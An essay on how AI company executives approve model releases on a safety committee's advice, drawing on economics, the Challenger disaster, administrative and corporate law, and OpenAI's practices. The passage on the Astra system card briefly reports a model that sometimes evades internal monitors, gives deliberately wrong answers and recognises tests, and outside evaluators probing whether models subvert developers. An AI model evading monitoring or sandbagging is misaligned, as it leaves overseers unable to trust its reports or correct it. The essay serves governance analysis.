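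A chief executive can easily check only part of most evidence on AI safety. They can confirm that a test took place and read the score, but can't easily confirm that the test would have exposed a dangerous model. Even so, an executive who asks what rules out the worst outcome will probably learn more than one who asks only whether the committee approves.

### Why busy executives know less

Learning takes time, so a superior stops when learning more is no longer worth the effort. In the model, this happens when (1 − αe)B equals the marginal cost of raising E. With the figures above, (1 − 0.72) × 100 is 28, so an extra percentage point of E is worth 0.28. If the committee understood the evidence only half the time, the extra point would be worth 0.60. An executive therefore has less reason to read when the committee is competent and shares the executive's aims, which is fine as long as the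 executive is right about the committee.

An overloaded executive has to work harder to learn the same amount. Suppose reaching a given E takes effort kE²/2, a fair simplification when E is small. The executive then chooses E = (1 − αe)B/k. If k is 280, E is 0.1. If more launches and other business double k, E falls to 0.05. The committee's real authority then rises from 81% to 85.5% even if it works no harder, with no visible change in the company's rules or the executive's signature.

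Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in this. A subordinate whose superior seldom intervenes has more reason to investigate, because his findings are more likely to settle the matter. They even argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. That is a reason not to ask executives to second-guess everything. But they distinguish their case from the monitoring of known misconduct, such as embezzlement, where closer checks do improve behaviour. A safety committee's work has elements of both. An executive can usefully check whether the committee saw the results of every promised test. But the search for dangers nobody has listed depends more on the members' initiative, which frequent overruling could discourage.

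The subordinate may also prefer the superior to know less. Let β be the share of his best outcome that he gets when she chooses for herself. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, the committee would want a well-informed executive only if the executive's preferred choice served it more than 90% as well as its own. A cautious committee advising an executive who is keen to launch might well keep its briefing short. At OpenAI, the executive receives the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation and rationale but has to ask for the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, so the SAG has considerable influence over how much the executive learns.

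### What a second check adds

An executive who signs on trust gives up most of the benefit of a second review. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of getting past the committee and a 30% chance of getting past an executive who judges it independently. Although the executive is a much worse judge than the committee, only 3% of unsafe models (0.1 × 0.3) get past both. If the executive approves whatever the committee passes, 10% are released.

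The example adapts an idea from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which studies how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors. The paper compares a hierarchy, in which two judges must both accept a project, with a "polyarchy", in which either can accept it alone. In the 1985 version, two equally good judges each accept a given project with probability p. The hierarchy then accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with p(2 − p). The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

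An independent executive can hold up many safe releases. If 50 of 1,000 proposed releases are unsafe, the committee passes five of the unsafe ones, and the executive stops 3.5 of those on average. If the committee also passes all 950 safe releases and the executive wrongly refuses 5% of them, the refusals hold up 47.5 safe releases, or about 14 for each unsafe one stopped. This is clearly worthwhile for preventing harms on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers, especially as a refusal usually means a delay, but not for preventing the release of a slightly annoying chatbot.

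The calculation assumes that the executive's errors are independent of the committee's. But the executive sees only the models that the committee has already passed, and the unsafe ones among them are presumably the hardest to recognise. An executive who works from the committee's summary will tend to miss whatever the committee missed. If the executive passes 80% of the unsafe models that the committee passed, 8% of all unsafe models get through, only slightly fewer than the 10% that would get through without a second check. Reading more of the same summary won't help much, but using a different source of evidence or asking about something the committee hadn't considered would.

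### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, concluded that the decision to launch was flawed, partly because the people who made it did not know that engineers had objected.

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed the contractors' work. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, was the third level, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review.

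The fault was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters. Since December 1982 NASA had classed them as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a secondary seal, it placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, waived the constraint six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight filled several inches of paper but did not mention the O-ring problems.

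On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than anything in their data. That evening, on a conference call, they advised NASA managers not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold made the rings harder and slower to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. The engineers' case had weaknesses, since hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify his concern.

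George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the boosters would fail, when normally they had to show the boosters were ready.

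More senior managers heard little or nothing of the objection. When Thiokol rejoined the call, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy discussed with Aldrich whether ships could recover parts of the boosters in rough seas. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue belonged at his own level and that he and his colleagues had already resolved it. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take it higher was his. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that some people at Thiokol had worried about the weather but that everyone now agreed there was no problem.

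Lucas was outside the formal chain of approval, but he testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost all against the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Witnesses speaking after seven deaths had a strong reason to say they would have acted differently, so their testimony needs some caution. Hardy's remark during the call is better evidence, because it shows that even a manager who thought the engineers were wrong treated the contractor's objection as decisive. Moore would probably have found it hard to approve the launch if the first recommendation had reached him.

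The Presidential Commission criticised Marshall for tending "to contain potentially serious problems and to attempt to resolve them internally" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1986). It also found that as the trouble with the joints grew, NASA minimised it in briefings for management. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Moore had formal authority over the launch, while Mulloy and Reinartz, two levels below him, had real authority over the seals. Moore could not have learned what he needed from the readiness reviews, even by reading every page, but one sentence about the engineers' first recommendation would have been enough.

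OpenAI's reporting chain from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to the executive is much shorter than NASA's, but concerns could be lost in a similar way within the committee. A statement that the SAG has addressed a concern could mean that new tests resolved it, or that the people who raised it gave up. An executive can find out which by asking what the committee first proposed to recommend and who still disagrees with the final version.

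### How long OpenAI has allowed for testing

A Washington Post article of July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal, gives the fullest account of a rushed AI safety review. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders had set a May launch date. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told the Post that some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

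A representative of the Preparedness team replied that a week had been long enough to complete the tests, though he conceded it was not the best way to do them. Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. The Preparedness team also warned the SAG that it would have little time to analyse the results. Aghion and Tirole note the same problem with company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept what they receive if they get involved only when the documents arrive.

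OpenAI's leaders did get involved earlier. In April 2024 the team's representative spoke to several of them, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback was a good safeguard because it made a release easier to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior accepts a proposal because refusing it leaves her with nothing. If she has a tested alternative worth nearly as much, she loses little by refusing on a suspicion. In the example above, any fallback worth more than 80 would make refusal the better choice whenever she hadn't understood the evidence. The plan could not protect against a danger that one hurried week of testing had missed.

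OpenAI promised in 2024 to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing time from months to days. OpenAI called that description unfair. Neither report should be taken to describe OpenAI's current practice. In 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It has also introduced alignment tests that can prevent even its own employees from using a model, and it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

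The four weeks ran from a finding to a release, though, and the SAG and the executive may have had much less time with the finished evidence. In the system card, OpenAI describes the decision in one sentence and doesn't say when the SAG received the final Safeguards Report or how long the executive had the SAG's recommendation before deciding.

### Who prepares the evidence

OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that in July 2026 it disbanded the Preparedness team, which tested GPT-4o. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

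After the denial, Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and described a single change, that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin left her original article up beneath the denial and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. She also noted that both accounts have senior staff within existing teams responsible for the separate areas. The dispute is over whether those people still form a team.

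In the original article, Constantin identified a more practical loss, that no single team now had the whole picture. This would matter most for dangers that span more than one area. Astra's skill at breaking into computers and its ability to evade monitoring are more worrying together than separately, and a specialist in one might not see the significance of the other. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain sees everything. That gives the executive one obvious person to ask, but if Jain's account leaves out an objection, the SAG and the executive may both miss it.

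The people writing the summaries have changed too. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report on the Financial Times story, Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic only in February and was staying at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, had left the company in the weeks before the story. OpenAI released its first Critical model soon after these changes. An executive who relies on summaries needs to know whose warnings to take seriously, and that is harder to learn when the writers change within a few months.

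In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which could give the executive a second source of evidence. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone could tell from their reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

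The assessors have less freedom to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose story the station carried, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

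Von Arx's complaint is serious in light of Challenger. Boisjoly's objection was missing from the official paperwork, and an outsider could have learned of it only by talking to him or his colleagues. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These restrictions don't necessarily stop Apollo from telling an executive what it has heard. But the first assessments mainly concern training and internal use, and a four-month study may finish too late for many release decisions.

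### What an executive could learn from a summary

Boise State Public Radio quotes Altman as saying at a conference in November that getting an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", but he did not describe what he himself reads before a release. CBS News' report on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't cover what the person who held the model back had read. Without such accounts from executives, outsiders can't quantify E for any real decision.

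At three minutes a page, an executive would need 15 hours to read a 300-page safety record, and more time to ask questions about it. Most of what executives know about a model must therefore come from summaries, so it depends a good deal on how someone else has condensed the evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day it released GPT-6 Astra, gives some idea of how condensing affects safety findings. It reduces them to seven points and refers readers to the full system card for more. Five of the seven lead with good news, such as better alignment, stronger resistance to jailbreaks, and wider monitoring for misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote the overview for the public, so the executive may have had something quite different.

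OpenAI discloses the main problem in the fifth point of the overview: Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. An executive who read only the overview would still learn that part of the safety case had weakened.

However, several details from the system card are missing, including how few of Astra's deliberately wrong answers the chain-of-thought monitor caught, how often Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished tests of Astra as an agent.

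Any of these omissions is reasonable in a short document. Together they are directly relevant to the overview's third point, that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence for that point comes largely from tests and simulations that Astra may sometimes have recognised as tests. An executive could accept that evidence after considering this problem, but one who had read only the seven points might not have known the problem existed.

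## How far an approver may rely on a committee

An executive who has read only a summary may still be making a real decision. Ministers and company directors routinely approve things that other people have studied for them, and courts have had to decide when such an approval is the approver's own. None of the courts' tests specifically governs the release of an AI model, but the judges faced much the same problem.

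### The Kansas City stockyards

In June 1933 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Agriculture, signed an order limiting what market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner had taken the testimony and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument. The agencies sued, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read any of the testimony or argument and knew only what his staff had told him.

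In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He allowed argument to be in writing and competent subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence, but the person making the decision had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified it. The Court didn't decide whether Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace had done so. It sent the case back so that the market agencies challenging his order could try to prove he hadn't.

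The government had argued that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that it was enough for them to "take full legal responsibility for their decisions". A chief executive who accepts the residual risk on a committee's advice could offer the same defence. The Court did not accept the government's argument. Wallace's order cited his "careful consideration of the entire record", but Hughes held that such statements could not settle the matter, because officials could then satisfy the law merely by asserting that they had complied. OpenAI's one sentence on its leadership's approval of GPT-6 Astra is a similar statement, which may well be true but is not evidence of what anyone considered.

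Hughes distinguished Wallace's conduct from delegation. If the acting secretary had heard the argument and then made the order himself, the only question would have been whether Wallace could delegate the decision to him. Hughes objected because Wallace had taken responsibility for deciding a case that someone else had heard.

OpenAI's chief executive may also delegate the decision, and could choose someone who has studied the evidence. By the reasoning in *Morgan*, this would be better than the chief executive signing on that person's word, provided the delegate was really free to refuse.

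#### What Wallace had actually read

The U.S. Supreme Court described how Wallace had reviewed the case when it returned to the Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. Wallace had dipped into it from time to time, taken the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. He then adopted all 180 findings, changing only a few rates. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

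That is probably more than many busy executives would do, and the Court assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough. It struck the order down because he had discussed the findings privately with the bureau that argued the government's case against the agencies, then adopted them without giving the agencies a chance to answer. The bureau had also written the findings, and the agencies first saw them when they received the final order.

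An AI company can easily repeat this fault if the people who want to launch a model also write the account of its safety. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is supposed to stand between the product teams and the executive, which helps, but less so if members who lost an argument never see how the majority described their position.

#### Why the rule is hard to enforce

Wallace later issued a new order covering the same years. The agencies questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his officials raised points in the agencies' favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge this way about how they reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought an official making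 a similar kind of decision deserved the same respect.

The 1941 decision kept the duty to consider the evidence but removed the most direct way of proving a breach, which was to question the official. Most of what the Court knew in 1938 about how much Wallace had read came from his own testimony. Since 1941 a challenger has usually had to rely on documents, so an official who signs a well-drafted order without reading the file is fairly safe from a successful challenge. Later decisions do allow questioning in exceptional cases, such as after a strong showing of bad faith.

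By contrast, a rule that the other side must see the findings first is easy to enforce, because the dates on the documents show whether it did. A company writing its own rules could similarly require that every dissenting committee member see the final recommendation and be allowed to attach a reply. An auditor could check that quickly, whereas a rule that "the executive will consider the evidence carefully" is almost impossible to check.

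Frankfurter's reasons for restraint also don't apply inside a company, because he was protecting one branch of government from another. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) owes the chief executive no such deference and could ask them what they read.

### What a British minister has to know

English courts started with a more permissive rule. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works and Planning requisitioned a factory, and its owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was, in law, the minister's own. *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a digest of the case, quotes Lord Greene's explanation that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

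Greene relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament for what officials did, not on what the minister knew. That duty included answering for giving an important task to someone too junior to do it competently. This is a good argument where there is a Parliament, but a chief executive answers mainly to a board, which meets in private and may never learn of a difficult decision.

The principle also has limits. Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, appealed against his 1975 convictions for trying to escape from internment, arguing that the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order for his detention. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' slides, reports that everyone agreed the Secretary of State had not considered the order, but the government relied on *Carltona* to argue that he didn't need to. Adams pointed to the wording of the law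 and the seriousness of the power. The UK Supreme Court agreed with him in 2020.

OpenAI makes no such exception for its gravest decisions, so a designate can approve even a model with Critical capability.

#### The kava-kava case

*Carltona* applies when an official decides in the minister's name. An executive signing off on a release is more like a minister who makes the decision personally, and *Carltona* doesn't cover what that minister must know. The Court of Appeal considered that question in 2005, after the government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. One minister had signed an order against selling it as a medicine, and another had signed regulations against its use in food.

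The National Association of Health Stores complained that the ministers had acted without knowing that Professor Ernst, a leading authority, opposed the ban and had published a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of earlier ones) to support his view. According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, a summary of the judgment, the lower court had held that the law treated the minister as knowing whatever the responsible civil servants knew. On that basis it didn't matter whether anyone had told the ministers about Ernst.

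The Court of Appeal rejected this. Civil servants can act for a minister, but what they know does not count as the minister's own knowledge. Ministers must know, or be told, enough to consider everything the law requires them to consider, though they needn't know every detail. The minister who banned kava-kava as a medicine knew enough, having received the expert commission's advice and knowing that Ernst dissented and, in summary, why. The court upheld both measures, and *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health*, a digest of the case, records the court's view that a minister's ignorance of particular research did not invalidate them.

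A chief executive could meet this test in five minutes without reading a Safeguards Report. The test would still rule out the argument that the executive must have taken a problem into account because the company's experts knew about it.

The judges never saw the briefing that the minister had received, as the parties agreed to rely on an official's description of it. The court remarked that it would otherwise have insisted on the document itself, because an honest witness can easily read a document differently from a judge. For the same reason, a board reviewing a past release needs the memo that the executive signed, since the committee may honestly misremember the memo.

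In 2022 the High Court found the British government's Net Zero Strategy unlawful because the minister responsible had not received the information needed to decide lawfully, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government Net Zero Strategy in breach of Climate Change Act*. Officials in the department understood the figures, but that could not make up for what the minister's briefing lacked.

### Directors who trust their experts

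Company law most strongly encourages reliance. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, which covers many large American companies, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence.

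The statute makes sense because few competent people would join a board if they had to redo the accountants' work. But it protects directors, and a chief executive approving a release acts as an officer. It would more naturally help members of the SSC who had relied on the SAG than the executive who signed. The condition that advisers be carefully selected is also awkward for an executive who appoints them.

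*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, is the best-known case in which directors lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated the company's sale at $55 a share. In September 1980 he explained the deal to the board in about 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary and had not seen the merger agreement. They approved the deal at the same meeting, which lasted about two hours.

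The chief financial officer told the directors that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. But he had studied whether a buyer could finance a purchase, not what the company was worth. Nobody asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at the figure, which he had suggested to the buyer himself.

The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. They could not claim to have relied on reports, because neither man had given them anything that counted as one. Van Gorkom didn't properly know the terms of the agreement he was describing. The majority wrote that a report is entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance".

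The dissenting judges had a point, since the directors were experienced and knew the business well, and the price was far above the shares' trading price. Two hours may be plenty for people who already understand the question, so it is hard to derive a minimum reading time from the case. The directors' more serious mistake was to accept a number without asking what it measured, and another two hours of listening to Van Gorkom would not have corrected it.

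### When the advice is the decision

Under European data law, the question is instead whether the adviser has in effect already decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces automated scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only an outline and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

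The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision by producing a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the lender would be unable to explain the score to the applicant, and the agency would not have to.

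The ruling concerns machines and personal data and doesn't directly cover a committee of people. But by the same reasoning, a chief executive who draws strongly enough on the SAG's recommendations leaves it with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. That might be a good arrangement, but outsiders should then worry less about the executive's diligence and more about who appoints the SAG, how it votes and whether anyone can question it.

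Regulators have tried to define what a person must contribute for a decision to count as more than automatic. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and that human involvement must not be a "token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office similarly expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation instead of routinely applying it.

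The regulators mostly had in mind a junior employee who may understand a case but doesn't dare to contradict the computer. A chief executive, by contrast, has clear authority but may be unable to judge whether a biologist's reassurance is sound. An adviser of their own could help with that, though less so if the adviser came from the team that wants the launch.

### A one-page memo

The kava-kava case and the 1938 *Morgan* decision both suggest that an approver who relies on a committee but still makes the decision needs a fair summary that includes the case against the recommendation. Under the data guidelines, the approver also needs the authority and competence to decide otherwise. *Van Gorkom* is the clearest warning against deciding with too little time. No court has combined these requirements into one test, and *Carltona* requires none of them of a minister who leaves the decision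 to a suitable official.

They also come from settings that differ from an AI release. Hughes contrasted rate-setting, where the agencies had a right to a full hearing, with "ordinary executive action", which a company's product launch more closely resembles. Nobody has a legal right to argue before the SAG. The Delaware cases concern duties to a company and its shareholders, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm aren't shareholders. Judges can also often undo a bad decision afterwards. During the stockyard case, a court held more than half a million dollars of disputed charges while their ownership was undecided. A company can withdraw a model from sale, but that doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

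With those reservations, suppose that a chief executive receives this memo about an imaginary model called Larch:

> We recommend releasing Larch to all paying users on Thursday. Larch has High capability in biology but not in our other tracked areas. Outside specialists made 2,000 attempts to obtain dangerous biological help, and three succeeded. We have fixed the weaknesses they used. Some members asked for more testing, and we have addressed their concerns. We judge the residual risk to be low. Please approve by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

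Every sentence in a committee's recommendation may be accurate, yet the approver may not learn from it that members disagree. Suppose the committee writes that it addressed members' concerns, but two of its nine members still want to wait two weeks because nobody has attacked the model again since the fixes. The majority "addressed" this concern by discussing it and outvoting them.

| Wording | What the chief executive still doesn't know | Closest case or guidance |
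|---|---|---|
| "three succeeded" | How skilled the specialists were, how long they had, and how dangerous the three answers were | *Morgan* (1936), on appraising the evidence |
| "We have fixed the weaknesses" | Whether anyone has tested the fixes | *Van Gorkom*, on asking what a figure or claim rests on |
| "addressed their concerns" | That two members still object, and why | The kava-kava case, in which the minister knew of the dissent and its grounds |
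| "by 5 p.m. tomorrow" | Whether refusing is a practical option | The data guidelines, on authority to change the decision |

The chief executive in this example knows less about the dissent than the health minister knew about Professor Ernst. The phrase about concerns is as uninformative as the reassurance a senior NASA manager heard on the morning of the Challenger launch.

The memo's length is not the problem. The committee could repair most of it by replacing the sentence about concerns with three others:

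> Two of our nine members advise waiting two weeks, because nobody has attacked Larch since we fixed the three weaknesses. The rest of us think our monitoring would catch anyone who found another. The current model can stay on sale in the meantime.

The memo still fits on one page, and the chief executive now has something to decide. They can ask how quickly the monitoring would catch a misuse and whether that is quick enough when the danger is a biological weapon, and they can call one of the two dissenters. This might take an hour and would require someone independent to judge the answers, but the chief executive would not need to read the 300 pages behind the memo.

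The approver might then still approve the release on Thursday. The majority could be right, and the cases don't show that an approver must side with a dissenter. The government banned kava-kava despite Ernst's objections, and the ban remained in place.

The revised memo still depends on the committee being honest and having a dissenter to report. A unanimous committee might have no contrary case to include, so the chief executive could ask one member to write the best argument for waiting. If nobody on the committee can produce one, the chief executive should probably show the evidence to someone outside it before signing.

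## What an executive answers for after signing

A chief executive who approves a hypothetical model, Larch, based on a fair memo has accepted its residual risk. If someone later uses Larch to help make a weapon, the executive could lose their career, be fined or face no penalty. Experiments and a few existing laws give some idea of whether the prospect of being penalized makes people more careful before they sign.

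### When having to answer improves judgment

Having to justify a decision does not reliably improve it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability could reduce people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People thought hardest and most self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it. The effect also depended on the audience. The table compares the review's conditions with the position of an OpenAI executive who may have to explain a release to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

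| Condition for better judgment | Position of the OpenAI executive |
|---|---|
| The person expects to explain the decision before forming a view | Uncertain, since the SSC can review a release but need not |
| The person doesn't know what the audience thinks | Doubtful, since the executive and the directors work together |
| The audience wants an accurate judgment | Probably met |
| The audience cares more about the reasoning than about a particular result | Possibly met, since the SSC has visibility into processes |
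| The audience is reasonably well informed | Partly met, since a computer scientist chairs the SSC and it can demand reports |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Met |

The first two conditions are the weak ones. People tend to offer what they know their audience wants, and once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons they were right. An executive who has announced a launch date before seeing the test results is already partly committed.

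It also matters whether people answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students invest a company's money in a product that then did badly. Students who expected to justify their reasoning put less additional money into it than those who expected to answer for results. An executive who answers only for results might likewise defend a bad release for too long.

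In a later ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, however, those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were wrong. An AI executive approves a few major models a year, and catastrophic harm is so rare that a careless approver could have a perfect record for a decade. For these releases, judging executives on their process is probably better, even though they can fake a good process on paper more easily than a good forecast.

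More accountability is not always better. Hall (2015) cites research linking it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock warned that having to answer to too many people can cause "analysis paralysis". He added that experimenters can control who answers to whom and under what rules, which is much harder in a real institution.

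#### Signing at the top of a form

For several years there seemed to be good evidence that signing could itself make people more honest. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people cheated less on forms such as tax returns if they signed before filling them in. The idea was attractive because moving the signature line to the top of a form costs almost nothing.

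A 2012 paper's finding that people are more honest when they sign at the beginning of a form rather than the end failed to replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported no effect in five related experiments or in a direct replication of one of the original laboratory studies. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also co-authored the 2020 one. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar, 2023), after other researchers found signs that someone had fabricated data in its field study of car-insurance customers.

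Some laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an explicit honesty pledge. But there is no good reason to expect a chief executive to become more careful merely because a form requires a signature. Any effect is more likely to come from what the executive has to do before signing, or from the penalty for signing wrongly.

### Chief executives who certify accounts

The largest test of requiring executives to sign personally began in 2002, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the internal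 controls meant to alert them to problems, and certify that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years.

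Researchers disagree about whether investors valued the signatures. In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), found that investors did not react to the certifications. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked only at bank holding companies and found that the shares of those that certified early rose roughly 0.3% to 0.6% on the day. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, which may explain why investors learned more from the signatures of bank executives.

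Share prices are only indirect evidence of conduct. A 2008 study by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys looked at conduct more directly, by examining how companies flatter their profits. After 2002 companies did this less through accounting judgments and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Much else changed in 2002, including the scrutiny of auditors, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signature. But it suggests that people under pressure may shift to whatever the rules cover less closely. An AI executive who faced prison over public releases might similarly choose to use models more internally, or to release a series of updates each too small to need a new review.

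#### Signatures from subordinates

No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a large company, so many ask divisional managers to certify their own figures first. The Act doesn't require this practice, known as sub-certification. At its best, it makes the people closest to the facts say whether anything is wrong, but it can also become a way of collecting evidence for the chief executive's defence.

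An AI company could ask the head of its biology tests to certify that the team had completed every planned test and had no unreported doubts. The form would need space for exceptions, and staff would have to be able to list them without harming their careers. Space shuttle contractors signed similar certificates, but the engineers' objection to launching Challenger did not reach the senior NASA officials who approved the launch.

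When a crime depends on knowledge, an executive who has heard the bad news is in more legal danger than one who hasn't. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to be charged under the certification rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs admitted taking part in an accounting fraud worth billions of dollars. Scrushy maintained that they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict may reflect doubts about the witnesses rather than a belief that he didn't know.

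Section 304 of the Act partly avoids this problem. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover the chief executive's bonuses and profits from share sales for the 12 months after the faulty accounts were first published. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the misconduct need not be the executive's own. A similar rule for AI would give executives a reason to look for problems in a safety case, because they would lose the bonus whether or not they had known. It could also make them too cautious about releases with small, well-understood risks.

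### Reasonable steps in British banks

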